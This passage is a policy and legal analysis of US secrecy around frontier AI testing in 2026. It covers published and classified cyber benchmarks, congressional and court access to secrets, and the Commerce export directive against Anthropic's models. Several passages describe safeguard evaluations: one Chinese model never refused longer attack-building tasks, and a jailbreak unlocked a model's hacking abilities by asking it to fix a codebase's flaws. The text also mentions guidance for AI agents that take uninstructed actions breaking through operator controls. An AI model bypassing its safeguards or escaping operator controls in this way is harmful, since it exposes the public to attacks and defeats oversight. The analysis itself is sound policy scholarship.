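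The center also tested safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused to continue in ten longer tasks that involved building an attack on real software without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did.

An appendix gave scores for leading American models, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview:

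| Test (% score) | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks on browser software) | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (285 hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench (rewriting software tools) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The test counts 16 capabilities an attack could achieve, such as running its own code on the target, and the model's score is the share it achieves across all the flaws. The center turned off the outer layer of safeguards on the American models for these tests, so an ordinary customer would probably have got less help.

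Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench and somewhat behind it on the puzzles. If the government had announced only that both models crossed a secret threshold, outsiders would not know that the models had different strengths, which might matter a lot to a bank deciding which attacks to prepare for.

American models were less visible in the next report, which the center published with the British institute on July 23. The text of UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3, another Chinese model, with "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the American group averaged 28.5. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on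 the target, the most serious outcome, while the American group did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. A reader of the text cannot tell whether one of the American models did much better than the rest.

Even so, publication let outsiders do some checking. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint report and about 21% in the center's report six days earlier. The difference may come from how the teams set up the test, and it is too small to change the conclusion. But outsiders can notice the difference and ask about it, which nobody without access can do with a score from the NSA's benchmark.

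Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) note in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the center published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17. ABC News's statement in November that the center "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad. It is closer to the truth for American models, since NIST's list in early December still showed no report since June devoted to one, but the center had published little about them on their own since 2024. The main loss is probably the reports it might have written about Mythos and later models, just when their hacking ability became a serious public issue.

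Officials may have exempted Chinese models from the pause, or relaxed it after a few weeks. Either way, the pattern is a problem for US AI regulators, because most of the companies they can supervise are American and the detailed public findings are about those companies' foreign competitors.

### A framework that is neither classified nor public

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline. The White House confirmed this two days later but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not.

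Constantin reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The next day, Semafor reported that those companies and Meta had not yet seen the details, ahead of a briefing that afternoon. Both accounts could be right if the companies had seen a draft but not the final text. Semafor also noted that companies left out of the briefing could find it complicated to decide whether to take part. A small developer might have to accept terms for government access to its most valuable product before reading them.

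### The center's new position

CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) around the end of September. Fasano and colleagues still called it CAISI on September 29, and NIST's AI page, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its present title by September 30. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI.

A change in who supervises the center may matter more. The Associated Press reported, in a story ABC News carried on November 8, that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who spoke anonymously. Critics worried that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others argued that the center could gain prominence and money from being closer to the president.

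The money would help it, because its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April its director lost the job within days of being hired, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been filling in.

There is no public evidence that the White House has changed a finding. But an informal arrangement is hard to examine from outside, since there may be no written instruction for Congress to request. It also weakens the main advantage of testing by a civilian agency, which is that people without access to the data can believe that technical staff decided the report's conclusions.

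### Does the benchmark need to be secret?

The best reason for classifying a benchmark is that publishing it would help attackers. Hickok (2026) criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but grants that secrecy prevents adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect. If a published benchmark listed 200 methods of breaking into a network, a foreign hacking team could compare its own methods with the list and concentrate on any that were missing from it.

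Secrecy also makes test results more reliable. Scale AI's policy head, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do well on the familiar questions without being as good at the underlying task. A developer that knew the exact threshold might also train its model to score just below it.

These are good reasons to hide the questions, and perhaps the threshold, but weaker reasons to hide every score. The center has published models' results on PortBench, which is private, without revealing the tasks. Scores on the NSA's benchmark could be more sensitive, because a detailed breakdown might show which types of attack American tools handle badly. A single overall score with a margin of error would reveal much less.

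The case for hiding the list of covered models seems weakest. The order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered frontier models where appropriate. If that program reaches many of them, thousands of people will probably learn which models are covered while the government still withholds that information from researchers and voters.

Hickok objects that the order doesn't provide for an unclassified summary to Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. Smaller companies, academics and journalists will not know what the threshold is, how officials set it, or how consistently they apply it. Cleared auditors could check the NSA's consistency without publishing anything sensitive. Other critics have proposed outside assessors. Neither audits nor outside assessors conflict with the argument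 about helping attackers, so that argument doesn't explain why the order omits them.

Hickok's comparison with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where the government publishes criteria and keeps reviewable records, is less convincing. The details of a crash test can help a car maker game the test, but a detailed hacking benchmark could teach someone how to attack a network. The comparison works better for procedure. The government could publish who reviews a decision and how a company can dispute it without describing any attacks.

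### What is still public

The government has continued to publish methods and advice. In October the center, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents take significant, uninstructed actions that break through the operator's controls. The practices, published in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The last two are to notify the government and to share information publicly. The NSA's participation shows that it can co-publish unclassified guidance when it chooses to.

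Companies also publish some results. On October 28, Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry test with 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis, where the same answer could serve a good or a bad purpose. Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate, with the best reaching about 67%. Models usually answered even when they had identified that a question might have a harmful use. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find them.

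DualChem is fairly close to what lawmakers need, since it gives a rough measure of danger without providing a recipe. However, accuracy on chemistry questions is only indirect evidence of uplift. A model could answer two-thirds of them correctly and add little to what a novice could find with a search engine, or get most of them wrong and still supply the one step the novice was missing.

The center's latest publication, a draft guide to measuring uplift, deals with that problem. The center released it on November 24 and is taking comments until February 22, 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). A common method could let universities, companies and foreign institutes produce comparable results. But to find out how dangerous a model could be at its worst, they would also need a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, which developers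 have little reason to give outside groups.

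## What legislators can learn and what they may do with it

Members of Congress have better access to official secrets than almost anyone else outside the executive branch, but they often have more trouble using a secret AI test result than getting it. Executive Order 14409 doesn't promise them any results, but they can ask for briefings, hold closed hearings and threaten the budgets of agencies that refuse.

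### How a secret reaches Congress

Members of Congress don't need security clearances to see classified information. Roll Call's *When it comes to security clearances, rules for others don't apply* (2021) reports that by tradition they are considered trustworthy because of their office, and that neither their colleagues nor the president can take that status away while they hold their seats. The House can punish a member who reveals classified information, up to expulsion by a two-thirds vote. House members, unlike senators, also swear a secrecy oath once per Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026).

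Most members depend on aides to read and explain technical material, and those aides need clearances. Under the rules in force in May 2026, each House member may have two cleared personal aides, but neither may have access to intelligence classed as sensitive compartmented information (SCI). Senators may also have two, or three if they sit on certain committees, such as Armed Services, and they can ask Senate leaders for a waiver. The Senate rules that the Congressional Research Service describes contain no similar ban on SCI.

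NSA findings about hacking may well count as SCI. If so, a representative's technology adviser couldn't read them even with a Top Secret clearance. The representative might have to read forty pages on software attacks alone in a secure room and try to remember the important parts. POGO, a watchdog group, argues in *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances* that such gaps weaken Congress's ability to legislate.

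Committees are better off because their chairs decide which staff positions need clearances and can build a cleared team. The two intelligence committees have the largest advantage, since agencies normally report intelligence activities to them. A House member from another committee who wants to see the House intelligence committee's files needs permission from its chair, who consults the committee's senior member from the other party. The member may get the whole file, part of it, only a briefing, or nothing. The committee also decides whether the member may take notes or bring a cleared aide, and the executive branch can ask it to restrict access further.

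By custom, officials may also brief only the "Four Corners" (the chairs and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees) on activities that could expose intelligence sources and methods. The NSA could plausibly treat an AI test this way if the test questions drew on its own hacking techniques, and only four of the 535 members of Congress would then know the result.

AI bills mostly go to committees other than the intelligence committee. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the FRONTIER Act, a major AI safety bill of July 2026, to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee. Those committees can request their own closed briefings, and a few of their members may also sit on the intelligence committee. But most of the people working on the text don't regularly receive secret test results.

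Congress can legislate in secret to a limited extent. The yearly intelligence authorization has a classified annex, and part of the fiscal 2026 annex has the legal status of public law, according to the Intelligence Committee's *Senate Report 119-51*. Any senator may read the annex under the committee's rules. Congress could use an annex to pay for more weapons tests, or to make the NSA report its results to the intelligence committees. An annex would be a poor place for a new duty on AI companies, because most of the people bound by it couldn't read it.

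### Knowing a result without being able to use it

Suppose a senator learns in a closed briefing that a model raised chemistry graduates' success rate at one stage of weapons work from 10% to 40%. The senator can vote for a safety bill because of it and urge colleagues to read the file, but can't cite the figure in open debate or tell voters what changed the senator's mind.

The senator also can't ask an uncleared chemist whether the test was sound. The comparison group may have had no internet access, for example, and a search engine might have helped them as much as the model did. The senator may have to rely on the agency that ran the test to point out this flaw. A senator who thinks the finding is weak also can't explain in public what is wrong with it.

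Either chamber can debate behind closed doors, under rules that the Congressional Research Service's *Secret Sessions of the House and Senate* describes. Members could then argue about the 40% figure with each other, but not with outside experts or voters.

A member of Congress could read the secret aloud. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate, and in 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. The Senate didn't punish him. But a member who did this with a classified AI test would risk their committee's relationship with the agencies, and couldn't take the details back if they turned out to help an attacker.

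Agencies have an understandable reason to want tight limits. They will probably give a committee more detail if they trust it to stay there. A few members with cleared staff can also examine a test more thoroughly than 535 members with an hour each.

### The Senate's power to release secrets

The Senate does have a lawful way to publish a secret over the president's objection. Section 8 of Senate Resolution 400, which created its intelligence committee in 1976, sets out the steps. Point of Order's *A Closer Look at the Senate's Procedures for Releasing Classified Information* (2014) goes through them in detail:

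1. The committee votes that disclosure would serve the public interest.
2. If the information is classified, came from the executive branch, and the executive branch wants to keep it secret, the committee consults the Senate's majority and minority leaders and then notifies the president.
3. The president has five days to object, personally and in writing, and must certify that the threat to the national interest outweighs any public interest in disclosure. Without an objection, the committee may publish.
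4. After an objection, the committee or the two leaders acting together may refer the question to the full Senate. Senators debate it in closed session, then vote in the open without revealing what the information is.

The Senate has to finish by the ninth day after the referral, so the process could be quick. But the referral is optional, and the matter can stop after the president objects.

The Anchorage Daily News (2013) reported that the committee had not used the provision in nearly 40 years. A year later Point of Order found no sign that the full Senate had ever voted under it. The procedure burdens everyone involved, and the committee has good reason to avoid a public fight with agencies whose cooperation it needs every week. The resolution's drafters expected such fights to be rare. The threat of a vote may sometimes have persuaded officials to release more, though that would be hard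 to see from outside.

In 2014 the committee wanted to publish its findings on the CIA's detention and interrogation program. It chose to ask the executive branch to declassify a summary rather than use section 8, and then spent about eight months negotiating, largely over what to black out.

The House intelligence committee has a similar rule and used it in 2018, when its Republican majority voted to release a memo criticizing the FBI's surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser. President Trump approved the release within days. A committee would find the rule much harder to use if it wanted to publish an AI test result against an administration's wishes.

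Congress can also order a declassification review by statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) cites a provision on the September 11 attacks in the 2022 intelligence authorization. A similar law could require an unclassified summary of AI tests every six months. The president could veto it, though. It could also leave officials a lot of discretion, as the September 11 provision did by telling them to declassify "appropriately".

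### Section 215 and the telephone records

The bulk collection of Americans' telephone records is probably the clearest case of legislators knowing a secret they couldn't use. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed in 2001, let the FBI ask a secret court to order businesses to hand over "any tangible things" relevant to certain terrorism and spying investigations. From 2006 the court accepted the government's argument that nearly everyone's call records were relevant, because investigators might later search them for links to terrorists. The NSA collected the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not their content. Few readers of the statute would have guessed that it allowed this.

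Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the intelligence committee, knew about the program. In May 2011, as the Senate debated whether to extend section 215, he warned that when Americans learned how their government had secretly interpreted the law, "they will be stunned and they will be angry." He couldn't say what the interpretation was. The Senate passed a four-year extension the same day by 72 votes to 23.

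The Justice Department wrote a classified paper about the program for members of Congress to read before the vote. Senators could see it, but the House intelligence committee didn't pass it on to the rest of the House, which had dozens of new members.

In March 2013 Wyden asked in an open hearing whether the NSA collected any type of data at all on millions of Americans. James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, answered "No, sir" and then "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was wrong but couldn't correct it in public.

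That June, The Guardian published a court order, leaked by NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that required Verizon to hand over its call records. Seven weeks later a House amendment to stop the program failed by only 12 votes. Outside reviewers, including the government's civil liberties board, then questioned the program's value. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that section 215 had never authorized it. Congress passed the USA Freedom Act a few weeks later, by 338 to 88 in the House and 67 to 32 in the Senate. The act ended bulk collection under section 215 and required the government to ask phone companies for records tied to a specific search term.

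Secrecy only partly explains the 2011 vote. Senators could have read the paper, and many who understood the program supported it. In 2013, voters, companies and courts became able to react. The Anchorage Daily News reported that critics blamed the intelligence committee for never trying section 8, but Wyden would have needed a majority of a committee whose leaders backed the program.

The important secret in this case was how officials interpreted a law. Publishing their interpretation would have told terrorists something about how the NSA worked but wouldn't have revealed whose calls analysts were studying. The closest AI equivalents are probably the definition of a covered frontier model and the legal authority that officials use to hold a model back. Officials could disclose at least the legal authority without revealing any test questions. A result about a specific attack would be harder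 to release and, for most legislators, less useful.

### What members have asked for in 2026

Members of Congress asking about AI testing this year have often relied on news reports. Senator Budd's letter of June 26 cites The Wall Street Journal as its source on the halt to the Commerce center's publications. His office released the letter on June 30 with the statement *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

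Budd (2026) argued mainly from competition with China, saying that published tests help American researchers and companies and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models. In the letter, Budd also welcomed the NSA's involvement and asked the White House to let the center publish "to the extent possible". Officials could agree to this request and still publish very little, because they would decide what was possible.

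On August 3, five senators, including Warner, wrote to six officials about a June 12 Commerce Department order requiring Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models (Office of Sen. Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The department fully lifted the restrictions eighteen days later, after negotiating privately with the company. The senators wrote that the government had cited an undisclosed security concern, "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding" (a jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards).

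They asked which standards, legal powers and officials lay behind such decisions, and whether outside experts could take part in the benchmarking. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. This format is sensible because it makes officials separate what needs secrecy from the rest. Warner, who sits on the intelligence committee, may well have known more than the letter shows. But an unclassified answer is useful even to a member who has had a secret briefing, because they can quote it.

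In a letter on August 13, Representative Ro Khanna asked the Commerce Secretary to justify the reported block on the center's reports. Khanna (2026) also complained that the center's latest evaluations of Chinese models had left out propaganda and censorship, which the center was supposed to study under the administration's AI plan. He cited the center's July report on Kimi K3, so he evidently knew that publication hadn't stopped completely.

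Other members, including Representative Greg Casar and dozens of colleagues, wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic on August 10 about recent security failures. Both companies replied, but neither gave everything the members had asked for, according to Casar's office in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

Clearances do not help legislators with the voluntary testing framework, which is reportedly unclassified. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the White House still had not released it on September 10. In October, two Democratic senators were asking how much the industry had influenced it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

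### The 2026 bills

This year's main bills, as sponsors and reporters describe them, deal more with who tests and audits models than with who may read secret results. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would put the Commerce center into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25, with funding of $20 million a year. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, offered an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it. Putting the center into law would make it harder to abolish or ignore, but wouldn't by itself make it publish its results.

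The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced with Representative Lori Trahan and others, would make large developers hire licensed auditors. The auditors would report to the center, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models.

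These audits could produce a lot of unclassified evidence that still isn't public. According to the legislative tracker PolicyRisk, the bill exempts the assessment reports from freedom-of-information requests. That exemption wouldn't stop Congress from asking for them, because the Freedom of Information Act doesn't authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress. Members outside the intelligence committees might find the reports more useful than a secret NSA score, since their uncleared staff could probably read the reports.

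A bipartisan Senate bill would direct the Defense Secretary to create reporting requirements for large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). The reports would presumably go to the Pentagon first, and Congress would learn what the department chose to pass on or what the defense committees demanded.

A coalition of advocacy groups wants Congress to go further and require independent audits. In a September letter to Senate leaders, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) posted, the coalition argues that lawmakers and the public can't really tell what the companies' models can do. That claim is too strong, given the scores that the American and British institutes published in July, but it is closer to the truth for unreleased models.

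### State legislators

State legislators have passed some of the main AI safety laws in the United States, including California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, but they have much less access to classified information than members of Congress. Their office gives them no right to see it. A 2010 executive order lets federal agencies sponsor state personnel for clearances, usually at the Secret level, and lets governors see classified information without a background investigation if they sign a nondisclosure agreement. The program mainly serves people who respond to threats, such as police and emergency managers. The chair of a state technology committee would need a federal agency to sponsor them and to accept that drafting a bill gives them a need to know.

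According to the Congressional Research Service, the tasks in Executive Order 14409 include expanding federal cybersecurity tools and services for state and local authorities. A state's computer staff could therefore get help against AI-assisted attacks while its legislature had no official way to learn which models the NSA considered most capable of them.

State lawmakers can write laws that don't depend on classified results. California's act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a developer can estimate its model's total without a government test. The act also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office. But computing power is a rough guide to danger, because a smaller model trained heavily on chemistry could give more help with a weapon than a larger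 general one.

Congress may take some of this work away from the states. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office describes the FRONTIER Act as a national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules, while the coalition behind the September letter wants states to remain free to add their own. Federal access to classified tests is an argument for a national standard, because federal experts are more likely to know which dangers are serious. That argument would be stronger if the House committees that would write the standard regularly saw the test results.

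## Regulators and courts that must give reasons

If Congress passes a national standard for AI, an agency will probably have to turn it into detailed rules, which companies will be able to challenge in court. A senator can vote for a bill because of a secret briefing without ever explaining the vote, but a regulator has to publish the reasons for a rule, and a judge who finds them inadequate can strike the rule down.

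### Why a secret test is weak support for a rule

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency normally publishes a proposed rule, takes comments from anyone, and explains the basis and purpose of the final version. People harmed by the rule can then sue, and the court will set it aside if the agency acted arbitrarily. Government lawyers can't defend the rule in court with new reasons, because the Supreme Court held in SEC v. Chenery (1943) that judges may consider only the reasons the agency gave when it acted.

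The act doesn't expressly tell agencies to publish their data. The federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many of these cases, read that duty into the act in Portland Cement v. Ruckelshaus (1973). The Environmental Protection Agency had limited the dust that new cement plants could emit, relying partly on tests at existing plants. It released details of some tests only after issuing the rule, and then didn't answer a manufacturer's criticisms of the test method. The court sent the rule back to the agency, objecting to rules that depend on data "known only to the agency".

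If the Commerce Department based new safeguards on the classified chemistry test that the senator couldn't discuss in public, developers couldn't criticize the test's method the way the cement manufacturer had criticized the dust tests. The department could publish the success rates and keep the rest secret, but that might not be enough. In 2008 the same court ruled against the Federal Communications Commission for blacking out parts of the staff studies on radio interference that it had used to support a rule.

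Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, wrote separately in the 2008 case that the Portland Cement requirement has no basis in the text of the act. He is now on the Supreme Court, which could narrow the requirement. Even if it did, an agency would need some evidence to show a judge that its rule was reasonable.

A regulator can still use a secret result to decide where to look. If a classified test pointed to one stage of weapons work, the regulator could pay a university to run a similar experiment with harmless chemicals, publish the results, and base the rule on them. But the public experiment would have to be a real reason for the rule. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, because the evidence showed that officials had contrived it.

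The act exempts rules that involve "a military or foreign affairs function" from notice and comment. Negotiators can't always explain in public why they want a rule, and the government may need to act before a foreign country can react. Some courts have applied the foreign affairs part only where a public process would have clearly undesirable international consequences. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared that this part covers all federal efforts to control the movement of goods, services, data and technology across US borders. But judges will decide how far the exception goes, as trade lawyers pointed out in Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025). A safety rule for chatbots that Americans use at home would be hard to fit under either part of the exception.

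Export controls have a much broader exemption. Section 4821 of title 50 of the US Code exempts most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the Administrative Procedure Act's requirements for both rulemaking and judicial review. The military and foreign affairs exception removes only the public comment process, so a court can still review whether a rule was arbitrary. A company that objects to an export control usually can't get that review.

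### The June 2026 export directive

Commerce Secretary Lutnick used export control law against Anthropic on June 12, 2026, three days after the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

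Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a license before giving any foreign person anywhere in the world access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He gave no basis for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg story in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to the *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), which the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed in a later lawsuit. The company switched both models off for everyone in response.

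The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell one company that it now needs a license for something. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that these notices take effect immediately, without public comment, and that BIS had used them before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the government doesn't publish these letters and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The public could read this letter only because Bloomberg obtained a copy and published it four days later.

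Anthropic learned little more from the government than the public did. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials gave the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic had also seen a written report that it believed had led to the order, and it later confirmed that Amazon researchers had produced it.

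The two sides described the finding differently. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, as Rozenshtein recounts. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full hacking abilities of the stronger model. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable ones found the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5.

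Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to reach this conclusion, but anyone with the Amazon report could easily check its claim by giving the same code to the same eight models. The administration's public accounts describe a danger but don't include test results that an outsider could check. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an unnamed official also gave Axios a different reason, which was that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. If that was the main reason, even a perfect fix for the jailbreak might not have satisfied the government.

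In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the decision came from "our evaluation of the risks". S&P Global (2026) reported that when asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said another part of the department handled assessments and cited the testing center. But Anthropic says the center's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, because strong safeguards may still be too weak for a model this good at hacking, so a court would want to see the evaluation before deciding.

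The dispute ended in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and its own foreign staff, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He lifted the remaining controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help its testers, and computing power.

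### What an affected party could contest

Commerce never had to defend the directive before a judge. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but one of its customers sued on June 23. Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, relied on the models and had Canadian developers working from Canada. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported.

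Legion had some good legal arguments. The regulation that Lutnick cited covers military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including China and Russia, whereas the directive applied to all foreigners. It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users see only the model's answers, not its weights or source code, and that BIS has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Commerce could reply that foreign labs can copy much of a model's ability by training their own models on its answers, or that some individual answers are controlled technology, a theory that Rozenshtein discusses. But in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

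None of these arguments requires a judge to see secret evidence. Legion or Anthropic would have had a much harder time arguing that the model wasn't dangerous, because the export statute bars the usual challenge that a decision was arbitrary. They could still claim that officials violated the Constitution or went far outside their legal powers. In 2022 the Washington appeals court considered such a claim from Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that BIS had put on a trade blacklist, and required the company to show that BIS had violated a clear and specific command in the statute. The company lost its bid for an injunction.

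The statute may contain one such command. On June 18, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They wrote that the law requires an interagency and public notice process before the department identifies a new technology as subject to control, and asked whether it had followed one. Kessler answered in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law didn't require one for this kind of letter. The members also asked for the technical evaluations and red-team reports, and for an explanation of why comparable models remained on sale. They offered to hold a classified roundtable if necessary.

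Legion dropped its case after access returned. One of its lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that the suit was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", but no court ruled on that question. An eighteen-day ban will often end before a court can rule. Judges can sometimes still decide a dispute that has ended if it was too short to litigate and is likely to recur, but they usually want evidence that the same plaintiff will face it again.

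Officials can also act without issuing an order. In late June OpenAI agreed, at the government's request, to limit its new models to partners the government had vetted, according to Protect Democracy's memorandum. An excluded customer would have found it hard to identify an official decision to challenge. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has tools to limit a model's distribution if they don't follow the voluntary process in the president's June order. A developer that receives an informal request may therefore feel it has little choice.

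### How American courts handle secret evidence

If a case like Legion's did go ahead and depended on a classified test, the judge could handle the test in several ways. These differ a lot in what the other side can see and in whether the government can use the secret evidence to win.

Judges sometimes review classified evidence that the affected party cannot see. In Jifry v. FAA (2004), two Saudi pilots had lost their American pilot certificates after the Transportation Security Administration judged them a security threat, and they saw almost none of the evidence against them. The appeals court read the classified file in private, found that it supported the decision, and ruled that the procedure was fair enough in the circumstances. A judge could review an AI evaluation in the same way, but might miss its weaknesses. Anthropic's main point in June was that weaker models could do the same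 thing, and few judges would think to ask about that after reading only the government's file.

The state secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of a case. The Supreme Court set out the modern version in United States v. Reynolds (1953). A B-29 bomber had crashed in Georgia in 1948 while testing secret electronic equipment. The widows of three civilians on board sued and asked for the accident report, which the Air Force refused to hand over. The Court held that a department head who has personally considered the matter can claim the privilege, and that judges shouldn't insist on reading a document if the circumstances show a reasonable danger that disclosing it would harm national security. The widows settled without seeing the report.

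The government later declassified the accident report, and a daughter of one of the dead men found it in 2000. It described the plane's poor maintenance and revealed little about the secret equipment. The families asked the courts to reopen the case, arguing that the Air Force had deceived the justices. An appeals court refused in 2005, partly because information about the aircraft and its mission could have seemed sensitive in 1953. Reynolds is a warning for AI cases whether or not the Air Force had deceived the justices, because nobody outside the Air Force could weigh its secrecy claim for almost fifty years.

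The privilege also limits the government, which can't rely on evidence that it has removed from the case. If Commerce had claimed the privilege over the evaluation of Fable 5, it would have had to justify the directive some other way, or persuade the judge to dismiss the case because no one could argue it safely.

Criminal defendants have more protection. Lutnick threatened criminal penalties in his letter, so a developer that ignored such an order could be tried. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, which would then apply, the judge decides before the trial which secrets the defense may use. Prosecutors can offer a summary or an admission of fact instead, but only if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to make a defense. If the government still refuses to release something the defendant needs, the judge can dismiss the charges.

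That happened to the prosecution of Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA station chief in Costa Rica accused of lying to investigators about the Iran-Contra affair. The judge ruled that Fernandez needed classified information about CIA stations and programs in the region for his defense. The attorney general refused to let the court disclose it, so the judge dismissed the case in 1989, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal the next year. A developer on trial over a dangerous model could put prosecutors in the same position by showing that it needed the government's test questions to defend itself.

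In civil cases, a company's most useful right may be to see the unclassified evidence. Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought several wind farm projects in Oregon, near airspace that the US Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases, objected, and in 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. The company got no explanation of the evidence. In Ralls v. CFIUS (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the Constitution entitled Ralls to see the unclassified evidence and respond before losing its property. The court heard this claim even though the governing statute barred judges from reviewing the president's decision itself.

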